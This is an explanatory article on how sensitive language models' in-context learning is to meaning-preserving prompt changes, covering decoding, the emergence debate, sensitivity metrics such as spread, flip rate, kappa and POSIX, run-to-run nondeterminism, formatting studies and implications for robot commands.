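# Sensitivity of in-context learning to small changes in the prompt, and its consequences for robots

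## In-context learning and what counts as a small change

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes what text is likely to follow. The text a user supplies is the prompt. When the prompt contains an instruction, worked examples, or both, a model can often perform a task it was not trained to do. Researchers call this in-context learning. They have also found that the model's output can change when someone rewrites the prompt without changing the task, for instance by rephrasing the instruction or reordering the examples. The extent of that variation is the model's prompt sensitivity. It may lead a chatbot to give a wrong answer. Engineers now also use language to command robots, so a change in the output can change how a robot moves.

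### From prompt to output

Here is a short prompt with three worked examples, made up for illustration:

```
Say where each item belongs: fridge or cupboard.

Item: milk
Place: fridge

Item: rice
Place: cupboard

Item: yogurt
Place: fridge

Item: dried pasta
Place:
```

Before the prompt reaches the network, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks, line breaks) and replaces each with a number. Many models use byte-pair encoding, which gives frequent strings of characters their own token and splits rarer strings into several. An extra space or a missing line break can therefore change the sequence the network receives, even if a human reader does not notice it.

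The network uses that sequence to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A decoding rule picks one token, the software appends it to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text until the output is complete. The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Sampling instead draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which depend on a setting called temperature. If the network gives token $v$ a raw score $z_v$, its probability at temperature $T$ is proportional to $e^{z_v/T}$, so a low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token and a high one makes the probabilities more equal.

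Suppose the model gives "cupboard" a probability of 60% and "fridge" 40% after the last line of the prompt. Greedy decoding prints "cupboard" every time. Sampling at temperature 1 prints it in about six runs out of ten, and at temperature 0.5 in about seven. For tasks with a fixed list of answers, experimenters often compare only the probabilities of the permitted labels instead of letting the model generate text freely. Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) did this with greedy choice in *Mind the instructions*. Given demonstrations $x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k$ and a new input $x$, the prediction is the label $y$ with the highest $P(y \mid x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k, x)$. This probability is conditioned on the whole prompt, so any part of the prompt can affect the answer.

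### Learning without a change to the weights

In 2020, developers usually adapted a language model by fine-tuning it. They continued its training on thousands of labelled examples of one task, which changed its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, without changing its weights. They specified each task only in the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contained only an instruction, a one-shot prompt added one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt held as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. The kitchen prompt above is few-shot, with three demonstrations. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot.

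Another of their tests, LAMBADA, shows more clearly what demonstrations contribute. It asks for the last word of a passage, but nothing in the passage indicates to an ordinary language model that exactly one word is missing, so the model also assigns probability to longer continuations. Brown and colleagues recast the items as fill-in-the-blank exercises with the answer after an arrow. With several such examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 86.4%, against 76.2% for a plain zero-shot version. With one example it scored 72.5%, worse than with none, and the same format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20%. Brown and colleagues suggested that the models need several examples to recognise the pattern.

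It is still an open question whether "learning" is the right word. The term was meant to be neutral about whether the model acquires a new task from the prompt or recognises one already present in its training data. In both cases, removing the demonstrations from the prompt returns the model to its previous state.

### What "emergent" means here

People often call in-context learning an emergent ability, and sometimes cite this as the reason it is unreliable. The word "emergent" has two meanings in this literature.

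In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) define emergence as behaviour "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed", and in-context learning is their prime example. GPT-3's developers trained it to predict the next token, and it gained the ability to pick up tasks from a prompt as a by-product. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) make the same point in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* when they ask how a model can learn from examples without being explicitly trained to do so. This description fits GPT-3 better than its successors, since developers now routinely fine-tune models on collections of tasks phrased as instructions.

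The other meaning of "emergent" concerns scale. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Performance stays near chance up to some size and then climbs steeply. GPT-3's few-shot arithmetic, for example, stayed close to zero in the small models and rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. But Brown and colleagues reported relatively smooth gains with size on most of their tasks, in all three prompt settings, so in-context learning as a whole improved gradually, even though the models weren't trained for it. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, list the loose use of "emergence" to mean in-context learning separately from Wei's definition.

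The abruptness itself is in dispute. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that it can come from the scoring. Let $p$ be the probability that a model gets a single token right, and suppose a task demands $L$ correct tokens in a row, as in adding long numbers. If the tokens are roughly independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is

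$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{L}.$$

With $L = 5$, raising $p$ from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.95 increases accuracy from 8% to 33% to 77%, while the expected number of wrong tokens, $L(1-p)$, falls from 2 to 1 to 0.25. The underlying improvement is steady, but the all-or-nothing score makes it look like a jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the GPT-3 family's outputs on two arithmetic tasks, changing only the metric from exact accuracy to a count of token errors, the jump smoothed out. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

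Wei and colleagues had already conceded that exact matching may disguise gradual gains, but thought this an incomplete explanation because classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice, also show jumps. Schaeffer replies that multiple-choice grading is itself a step function, and that the jumps of LaMDA, a Google model family, vanished under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities. However, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports sharp improvement on two exam-style benchmarks even under the Brier score, once training loss falls below a threshold. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained on addition from different random starting points still fell into distinct clusters of performance under a continuous metric. Berti and colleagues add that counting token errors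 is a poor measure of arithmetic, since an answer of 2724 where 9724 is correct has one wrong token but is off by 7000. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) fairly attributes some of the reported jumps, but not all, to metric choice.

Resolving that dispute would not show whether a model answers consistently when its prompt changes, because abruptness is measured by comparing different models on the same prompt. A model family could jump from guessing to perfect accuracy between two sizes, and the larger model would then answer correctly under every wording. Another family could improve smoothly and still change its answers whenever the prompt's layout changed.

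The lack of explicit training for in-context learning doesn't imply that it is erratic either. Language models also learned English spelling from next-token prediction without explicit training, and few users would call their spelling erratic. But plain next-token training doesn't penalize a model for answering two phrasings of one question differently, so any agreement between the answers is a by-product of the data. This is a reason to test for consistency, although a model might pass.

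One part of Schaeffer's argument does apply here, because greedy decoding followed by right-or-wrong marking is also a step function. If a new wording lowers "cupboard" from 51% to 49% and raises "fridge" from 49% to 51%, the recorded answer changes even though the model's probabilities barely do. Telling such near-ties from large shifts is a measurement problem.

### Five kinds of small change

The kitchen prompt can illustrate each kind of edit that researchers have studied.

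| Kind of change | An instance in the kitchen prompt |
|---|---|
| Punctuation and layout | Write "Item - milk" in place of "Item: milk" throughout, or delete the blank lines |
| Wording of the instruction | "For each item, state whether it goes in the fridge or the cupboard." |
| Order of demonstrations | Put rice last, so that "cupboard" is the label nearest the question |
| Labels and names | Replace "fridge" with "refrigerator" in the instruction and in every example |
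| Irrelevant added text | Begin with "The kitchen has two windows." |

Dried pasta still belongs in the cupboard after any of these changes, so they preserve the prompt's meaning. A change preserves meaning if a competent reader would still give the same answer or carry out the same task, however many characters it alters. Changing "belongs" to "does not belong" reverses the task, but rewriting the whole instruction may leave the task the same.

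Weber and colleagues draw a related distinction between variance factors and invariance factors. Variance factors, such as model size or the number of demonstrations, are expected to change the output, and the change may be wanted. Invariance factors should not affect a good model's output. This sorting does not quite match the reader's standard. They classed equivalent instructions as an invariance factor when models scored similarly with them, and as a variance factor when one group of instructions led to high scores and the other to low scores. This suited a study of which design choices matter, but it means that what counts as a harmless rewording depends partly on the model's performance. They also expected answers to stay the same when the demonstrations came from a different task, which could make a human reader hesitate.

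The definition is harder to apply to robots because the meaning of an instruction depends partly on what is in front of the machine. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026), a study of robot commands, assigns each task a set of admissible rephrasings that preserve the goal, and looks for pairs within the set that differ by one edit but produce significantly different success rates. Which rephrasings are admissible can change with the scene. If a mug is the only vessel on the table, "pick up the mug" and "pick up the cup" call for the same movement. If there is a paper cup beside the mug, "cup" fits both objects. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) counts an instruction as unambiguous only if it picks out a single target, or a fixed set of targets, and its action has no conflicting readings, so "pick up the cup" is now ambiguous. A robot that reaches for the paper cup, or stops to ask, has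 not shown prompt sensitivity, because the experimenter changed the task by rewording the command.

Text-only tasks have doubtful cases too. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, gave models a pair of sentences and asked whether the first supports the second, contradicts it, or leaves it open. They kept the pair fixed and varied whether the prompt drew attention to support, contradiction or missing information. The correct label is the same in all three versions, so a careful reader should give the same answer each time, and on the strict definition these edits preserve meaning. Yet each version also hints at what to look for. Some of the change in behavior may come from the model following that hint, so it would be odd to attribute all of it to instability.

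### Repeated runs and deliberate attacks

Outputs can vary from run to run even when the prompt stays the same. With the 60 to 40 split from earlier and sampling at temperature 1, two submissions of the identical kitchen prompt will produce different answers 48% of the time ($2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4$). An experimenter who samples one answer from each of two wordings and finds a difference has therefore learned very little, because the same difference might have appeared without any rewording. Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but small numerical differences between runs on shared hardware can still change the output when two options are nearly tied. To establish prompt sensitivity, an experimenter has to show more variation than repeating one prompt produces.

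Deliberate attacks are also a separate matter, because the concern here is the variation that well-meaning people introduce without noticing. An attacker may use the same edits, but someone who tries thousands of harmless-looking typos and keeps the one that breaks the model has found a worst case, which may be very rare among the prompts that ordinary users write. Other attacks hide a new instruction in the text, which changes what the prompt asks for and so is not a meaning-preserving change.

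### Two routes from language to a robot

Engineers make robots follow language commands in two main ways. They can prompt a general language model to turn a request into a plan or a list of actions for the robot to execute, a use that Wei and colleagues noted in 2022. Or they can train a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that takes camera images and a command and outputs the robot's movements directly. Only the prompted model performs in-context learning in the strict sense, since a VLA learns to respond to commands during training and its prompt usually contains no demonstrations. A VLA may still act differently when the command changes from "mug" to "cup", but explanations that work for few-shot prompts may not apply to it.

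## How prompt sensitivity is measured

Suppose a model answers the same $N$ questions under each of $K$ prompts that differ only in ways that preserve their meaning. The results fill a grid with one row per question and one column per prompt. Write $y_{ik} = 1$ if the model answers question $i$ correctly under prompt $k$, and 0 if it doesn't. The score of prompt $k$ is the average of its column, $a_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_{ik}$. Many common measures of prompt sensitivity use only these averages, so they don't reflect which questions the model got right.

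### Comparing whole scores

Spread is the best score minus the worst:

$$\text{spread} = \max_k a_k - \min_k a_k .$$

*POSIX* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2024) credits Sclar and colleagues with introducing spread to compare prompt templates. Spread depends on only two of the $K$ prompts, and adding prompts can widen it but never narrow it, so a spread over 50 prompts is not comparable with a spread over five.

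The standard deviation across prompts uses every score:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (a_k - \bar a)^2},$$

where $\bar a$ is the mean score. It can hide a rare disaster. If nine prompts score 80% and one scores 50%, the standard deviation is 9 points. It is also 9 points if five prompts score 71% and five score 89%, although no prompt in that set does badly.

A company whose customers write their own prompts may care most about the worst-prompt score, $\min_k a_k$. This score depends heavily on which prompts the experimenter included, and one odd prompt can determine it. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports a variant, the drop from the original prompt's score to the lowest score among a group of altered prompts, along with the range of scores within the group. When the researchers paraphrased multiple-choice questions for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta,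 the worst paraphrase scored no lower on average than the original wording, but the range was 2.4 points because some paraphrases raised the score.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a ratio to test agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools:

$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\!\left(\frac{\text{accuracy on paraphrases}}{\text{baseline accuracy}},\, 1\right).$$

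$R_{\text{prompt}}$ is a model's average score on five generated paraphrases of each task divided by its score on the original wording, capped at 1. Because of the cap, any improvement counts as perfect robustness. A model that scores 60% on the original wording and 80% on the paraphrases gets 1, while a model with those scores reversed gets 0.75, though the rewording changed both models' scores by 20 points. Averaging can also hide a large drop on one paraphrase. If a model scores 80% on the original wording and on four paraphrases but 40% on the fifth, $R_{\text{prompt}}$ is still 0.9.

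Benchmarks exist largely to rank models, so some researchers check whether the ranking survives a change of prompt. Take $n$ models and let $d_m$ be the difference between model $m$'s rank under prompt $k$ and its rank under prompt $l$. If there are no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho_{kl} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_m d_m^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

which equals 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The mean over all pairs of prompts gives a single figure. If a new template costs every model 20 points, the figure stays at 1. If two neighbours among four models swap places because one gained a tenth of a point, the correlation for that pair of prompts drops to 0.8. Romanou and colleagues report a cruder count, that a single alteration changed the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases, which doesn't indicate how far the models moved.

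All these measures depend on how answers are scored. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), which compares model rankings across 12 prompt templates, attributes much of the reported sensitivity to scoring methods that reject correct answers when they are worded unexpectedly. If a script accepts only "cupboard" and a new instruction leads the model to write "in the cupboard", the grid records a change even though the two answers mean the same thing.

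### Equal scores, different answers

Here is a made-up result for 100 questions and two equivalent prompts.

| Questions | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–70 | right | right |
| 71–80 | right | wrong |
| 81–90 | wrong | right |
| 91–100 | wrong | wrong |

Both prompts score 80%. The spread and standard deviation are both 0, the worst-prompt score is 80%, and $R_{\text{prompt}}$ is 1. Yet 20 answers flipped, ten in each direction. Average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, and a person who needs the answer to question 75 is not helped by the improvement on question 85.

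The flip rate works along the rows of the grid:

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\,\bigl|\{\, i : y_{ik} \text{ is not the same for every } k \,\}\bigr| .$$

In the example, the flip rate is 20%. Suppose that switching from one prompt to another changes $g$ of the $N$ answers from wrong to right and $l$ from right to wrong. The scores then differ by $|g-l|/N$, while the flip rate is $(g+l)/N$. The flip rate is therefore at least as large as the difference in scores, but it can be much larger. Two prompts that both score 80% can have any flip rate from 0 to 40%.

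Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, use a broader version for multiple-choice tests. They rotate the answer options and count a question whenever the model's chosen option changes, which requires no answer key. A switch from one wrong option to another also counts, so questions 91–100 could add up to ten more changes to the example. A low flip rate doesn't show that a model answers well, since a model that always picks the same wrong option never flips. Ok and colleagues found that one remedy, combining the model's answers to an option order and its reverse, reduced flips partly by making the answers to some questions consistently wrong. They recommend reporting accuracy as well. The flip rate also rises as the experimenter adds prompts, and it counts a small change in the model's probabilities that reverses a near-tie the same as a large one.

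Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *The ICL Consistency Test*, built a ready-made instrument that also compares answers question by question. It takes 600 items from each of two datasets in which the model judges how one sentence bears on another, and presents every item in 96 setups, or 57,600 prompts per dataset. The setups combine simple choices: two demonstrations or five, one of two equivalent instructions or the other, demonstrations with mixed labels or all with the same one. For each choice, the test compares the model's predictions before and after the switch, with everything else fixed, using Cohen's kappa:

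$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Weber and colleagues calculate it from predicted labels, but it can also be calculated from the right-or-wrong marks in the example above. The two prompts agree on 80% of questions, while chance would give $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$, so $\kappa$ is only 0.375.

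Across eight models from the LLaMA and Alpaca families, the highest kappa for any choice was 0.75. Those models are now old, and a low kappa is not always a fault. For example, demonstrations that all carry the same label give the model less to learn from, so a change in its predictions may be reasonable. Weber and colleagues therefore also estimate how much each choice raises or lowers accuracy. They calculate kappa using only predictions that are permitted labels, so answers in the wrong format do not lower it.

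### Changes in likelihood

A grid of right and wrong marks can't show how close each answer came to changing. Chatterjee and colleagues designed POSIX, short for prompt sensitivity index, to use the model's probabilities instead. If wording makes no difference to a model, a given response should be about equally probable under every equivalent prompt. Let $x_1,\dots,x_K$ be equivalent prompts for one question, $r_j$ the response that the model generates under $x_j$, and $L_j$ the length of that response in tokens. The sensitivity for that question is

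$$\psi = \frac{1}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{1}{L_j}\left|\log \frac{P(r_j \mid x_i)}{P(r_j \mid x_j)}\right| ,$$

and POSIX is the average of $\psi$ over all questions.

The dried pasta example from the kitchen prompt, with each answer treated as one token, shows how this differs from counting flips. If "cupboard" has a probability of 90% under one wording and 60% under another, greedy decoding prints it both times, so the answer doesn't flip, but $\psi = \log(0.9/0.6) \approx 0.41$. In the earlier near-tie, where the probability of "cupboard" falls from 51% to 49%, the answer flips, but $\psi$ is only about 0.04.

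Chatterjee and colleagues tested open models from 2023 and 2024, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on each question in 20 misspelled versions, 20 templates and 20 paraphrases. For Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, the POSIX sensitivity index was 0.08 for misspellings, 0.16 for paraphrases and 1.12 for templates. Because the index is a logarithm, 1.12 corresponds to a typical threefold change in probability per token. On open-ended requests, paraphrases had the largest effect on most of the models. Larger models were not reliably less sensitive than smaller ones.

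POSIX doesn't measure correctness, so a model that is confidently wrong under every wording scores close to zero. Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge that two responses with the same meaning may have very different probabilities, so POSIX can also count harmless variety as sensitivity. The calculation requires the probability of a whole given response, which many commercial services don't provide. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the number of prompts, and 21 prompts require 420 comparisons per question.

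### Repeating every prompt

If the model samples its answers, a single entry in the grid is partly luck. Say that a question has probability $p_1$ of a right answer under one prompt and $p_2$ under another. Two runs of the first prompt differ in correctness with probability $2p_1(1-p_1)$. A run of each prompt gives different results with probability $p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)$. Subtract from this the average of the two same-prompt rates, and what remains is exactly

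$$(p_1 - p_2)^2 .$$

If a rewording lowers the chance of success from 80% to 60%, a run with the original prompt and a run with the reworded one will have different outcomes 44% of the time. Two runs of the same prompt would differ 40% of the time, averaged across the two prompts. Someone who ran each prompt once and counted how often the outcome changed might attribute all 44 percentage points to the wording, although it added only four.

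Spread has the same weakness. If wording has no effect on a model, and the model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, an experimenter who samples it once per question under each of ten prompts will still see an average spread of about 12 percentage points.

Running every prompt several times makes it possible to tell these effects apart. The repeats give an estimate of $p_{ik}$, the chance of success on question $i$ under prompt $k$, and the total variance then splits into three parts:

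$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_i(\bar p_i)}_{\text{questions}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i[\operatorname{Var}_k(p_{ik})]}_{\text{wording}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{i,k}[p_{ik}(1-p_{ik})]}_{\text{run to run}} ,$$

where $\bar p_i$ is question $i$'s average over the prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the variance due to questions from the variance due to sampling in this way, and *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) includes prompt variants as a further component. Averaging over more runs shrinks the run-to-run part. It does nothing for an experimenter who tried too few wordings.

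Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so their "prompt" component also includes run-to-run variance. They acknowledge this and treat their figure as an upper bound. Their calculation would attribute 31% of the variance in the 100-question example to the prompt, but the grid could have looked the same if A and B had been one prompt submitted twice to a model that samples its outputs.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses a design that needs fewer runs. It measures the standard deviation over ten random seeds with a fixed wording, and separately over 30 wordings at temperature 0. This separates variation due to the seed from variation due to wording, as long as repeated runs at temperature 0 give the same output.

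The importance of running each prompt repeatedly depends on what the experimenter scores. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in originality and repeated sampling for 11%. For fluency the shares were 4% and 34%, so comparing one output from each of two prompts would reveal almost nothing about how the prompts affect fluency. Measuring the effect of wording on a single question takes even more runs. With 20 runs under each of two wordings and a success rate near one half, chance alone can produce a difference of about 30 percentage points.

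### Different outputs at temperature zero

The small numerical differences that can change an output even at temperature 0 come from rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, $(100 + 0.4) + 0.4$ comes to 100 because each 0.4 is rounded away, while $100 + (0.4 + 0.4)$ comes to 101. A language model computes each token's score from a very large number of such sums.

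Rounding would be harmless here if the machine always added numbers in the same order, but it often doesn't. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) relays an explanation from researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. A server groups requests from several users into a batch, and its arithmetic routines may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. Rerunning the same batch can give identical results, but a user can't control which other requests arrive at the same moment.

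The resulting differences are tiny at first, but *LLM-42* (2026) describes how they carry through the network's layers and from one token to the next. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), they can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. After one different token, the model is continuing a different text, so long answers can diverge completely. The size of the differences also depends on the number format. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the probability of the top token varied by a few tenths of a percentage point in BF16, a common 16-bit format, and by less than a tenth in FP16, which keeps more digits.

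Engineers can prevent much of this with routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving software has begun to adopt them. Without such routines, an experimenter has to repeat prompts even at temperature 0. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times at temperature 0 and scored consistency between runs separately from $R_{\text{prompt}}$. But users could not set the temperature of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, so differences between those models' runs may also come from ordinary sampling.

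### Irrelevant text and the answers it changes

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, looked for the pattern of the 100-question example in recent models. They tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks, the multiple-choice MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond and the open-ended Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA Verified. Before each question, they placed about 10,000 tokens of gibberish made of random lowercase strings of three to eight letters, with recognisable English words filtered out. At temperature 1, each model answered each question 20 times without the gibberish and 20 times with it, twice for each of ten different gibberish texts.

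For each question they calculated $\Delta_i$, the success rate with the gibberish minus the success rate without it. The average of $\Delta_i$ is the change in accuracy. The average of $|\Delta_i|$, which they call instability, counts gains and losses alike. Worst-tail degradation is the average fall in success rate among the 10% of questions where it fell most. Twenty runs leave a lot of noise, so they also simulated experiments in which the gibberish had no effect, by resampling the answers given without it. They then subtracted the instability and degradation found in these simulations from the measured values. On MMLU-Pro, the uncorrected worst-tail degradation for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 20.6 points, of which 10.6 were noise.

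| Model, on MMLU-Pro | Change in accuracy (points) | Instability (points) | Worst-tail degradation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning) | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

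GPT-4.1's accuracy did not change, but its success rate fell by about 20 points on the tenth of questions with the largest drops. Zhang and colleagues report shifts in success rates, not counts of flips in each direction. Their figures are still enough to estimate total gains and losses, because the change in accuracy is gains minus losses and instability is gains plus losses. GPT-4.1 gained about 2.2 points and lost about the same. GPT-5.4 gained about 1.3 and lost 3.4, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 4.1 and lost 1.8. Success rates on most questions hardly changed, and the most improved tenth and the most degraded tenth accounted for 88% of the total change.

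Few users put pages of gibberish before a question, but ordinary web pages and earlier question-and-answer exchanges also made GPT-5.4's answers less stable, and as few as ten tokens of gibberish had a measurable effect. A more serious limitation is that the models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Even a low level of reasoning sharply reduced both instability and worst-tail degradation for GPT-5.4. Asking GPT-4.1 to work step by step cut its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. In both cases, some questions were still badly affected.

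The questions affected were mostly different for each model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' question-by-question changes was 0.00. Two models' lists of their most degraded 10% of questions overlapped by 9% on average (the questions on both lists as a share of those on either), compared with about 5% for random lists. Noise could have hidden a weak relationship, so Zhang and colleagues checked how well each model's own pattern repeated across separate halves of its runs. It repeated well enough that a true correlation of 0.30 between models would still have shown up as at least 0.22. An experimenter therefore can't rely on one model to find the questions that are fragile in another. Within a single model, the pattern was somewhat consistent, with an average correlation of 0.37 between GPT-5.4's question-by-question changes on MMLU-Pro under different kinds of irrelevant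 text.

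## Changes to formatting and to the wording of instructions

Changing a prompt's layout while keeping every word the same is a clean way to test whether a model responds to something other than meaning. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) ran a large early study of formatting in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. The models they tested are now several generations old, but later papers still cite their figures.

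### Generating equivalent formats

Sclar and colleagues wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates prompt layouts. Its basic unit is a field, which consists of a descriptor such as "Item", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text. The rules can change the descriptor's capitalization, the separator, and whatever joins one field to the next. In a list of options they can also change the numbering (A, 1 or I) and the brackets around it. From one demonstration in the kitchen prompt, the rules could produce these versions:

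```
Item: milk
Place: fridge

ITEM - milk || PLACE - fridge

item::: milk
place::: fridge
```

Two formats count as equivalent only if they have the same structure and the same descriptors, so "Item" may become "ITEM" but never "Product". Separators that match in the original must still match after the edit. If the options change from A and B to I and II, the instruction must change too. These restrictions make it hard to argue that any edit altered the task, although some of the layouts look odd.

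The tests covered 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection with human-written instructions; 19 were multiple-choice and 34 were text classification. The models were Meta's LLaMA-2 in three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon-7B with and without instruction tuning, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each prompt contained one or five demonstrations, always the same ones in the same order, because order has effects of its own. For the open models, the main results use probability ranking, which counts an answer as correct if the right option is the most probable of the permitted ones. These probabilities weren't available for GPT-3.5, so Sclar and colleagues checked whether its output began with the right answer (prefix matching).

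### Searching for the best and worst format

Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each takes 320,000 answers per task. Accuracy doesn't change smoothly enough to reduce this number by starting from one format and repeatedly making small improvements. Sclar and colleagues made two single-element changes in a row and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in 32% to 34% of cases, about the one third expected if the three scores were in random order.

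Their tool, FormatSpread, instead samples formats at random and treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and has a limited number of pulls. Here each format is a machine, and a pull means scoring that format on a small batch of new questions. Suppose format $k$ has produced $S_k$ correct answers to $N_k$ questions. A method called Thompson sampling represents what these results imply about the format's true accuracy as a probability distribution and draws a random value from it:

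$$\theta_k \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha + S_k,\; \beta + N_k - S_k).$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ encode a starting guess, which Sclar and colleagues based on the original format's accuracy. FormatSpread tests the format with the highest draw, updates its counts and draws again. A format with few results still gets tested because its distribution is wide and sometimes produces a high draw, while a format with many wrong answers rarely gets tested. After using half the budget, FormatSpread keeps its earlier results and starts testing the format with the lowest draw, to find the worst one. With 320 formats and a budget of 51,200 answers, its estimate came within one percentage point of the true spread, compared with within four points when the same budget was divided evenly among the formats.

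### Typical spreads and extreme ones

| Model | Formats sampled | Scoring | Median spread over tasks (points) | Largest spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several open models | 10 | Probability ranking | 7.5 | 76 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, one demonstration | 320 | Probability ranking | 17.1 | 87.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 320 | Prefix matching | 6.4 | 56.2 |

The 76-point spread comes from a single task with LLaMA-2-13B and is the largest of several hundred. It became the study's best-known result, and both *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) and *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) quote it. The median spread of 7.5 points better reflects an ordinary task, but it is still the gap between the best and worst of ten formats. Someone who alters one separator or one capital letter will usually see a smaller change. Under probability ranking, only 11% of such single changes moved accuracy by five points or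 more.

Sclar and colleagues estimated that testing 20 formats instead of ten would widen the spread by at least five points on about 17% of tasks, so the first two rows of the table do not show that the largest model was the most sensitive.

In the 87.6-point case, a task with two answer options, LLaMA-2-70B scored 92% under its best format and 4% under its worst. Random guessing would score about 50%, so under the worst format the model could still tell the options apart but almost always chose the wrong one.

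The scoring method also affects the measured spread. With prefix matching, the open models' median spreads rose to between 12 and 28 points, partly because some outputs matched none of the permitted answers. For the Falcon models, the share of outputs that matched any permitted answer correlated with accuracy at 0.93 or higher. The scoring method can also change which format scores higher. On one task, labels with colons scored 4% and labels without them 83% under probability ranking, but under prefix matching they scored 61% and 33%. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), which analyses 140,000 outputs from four models, also links much of the variation in accuracy to whether a script could parse the answer. *Flaw or Artifact?* makes a broader objection that also covers scoring by probability. Parsing failures alone cannot explain the 7.5-point median spread, because probability ranking requires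 no parsing.

Changing the format could also reverse a comparison between models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points under one format, the other model won by at least two points under another format 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant, so a researcher who tried only one of the formats would have had significant evidence for a wrong general conclusion.

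No format suited every model. When one format beat another with LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so with LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar result for very simple questions about whether an item belongs to a set. In one group of templates, none was perfect for all seven models tested, and most of those that were perfect for any model were perfect for only one. Researchers who give every model the same prompt may therefore favour one of them without knowing it.

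### One character between demonstrations

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, made an even smaller change, varying only the character that separates one demonstration from the next. They tried 30 choices, such as a newline, a comma, "#" and "&". The questions and demonstrations stayed the same, so the edit preserves meaning, though some choices are awkward. For example, a question mark directly after a worked answer could look like doubt about it.

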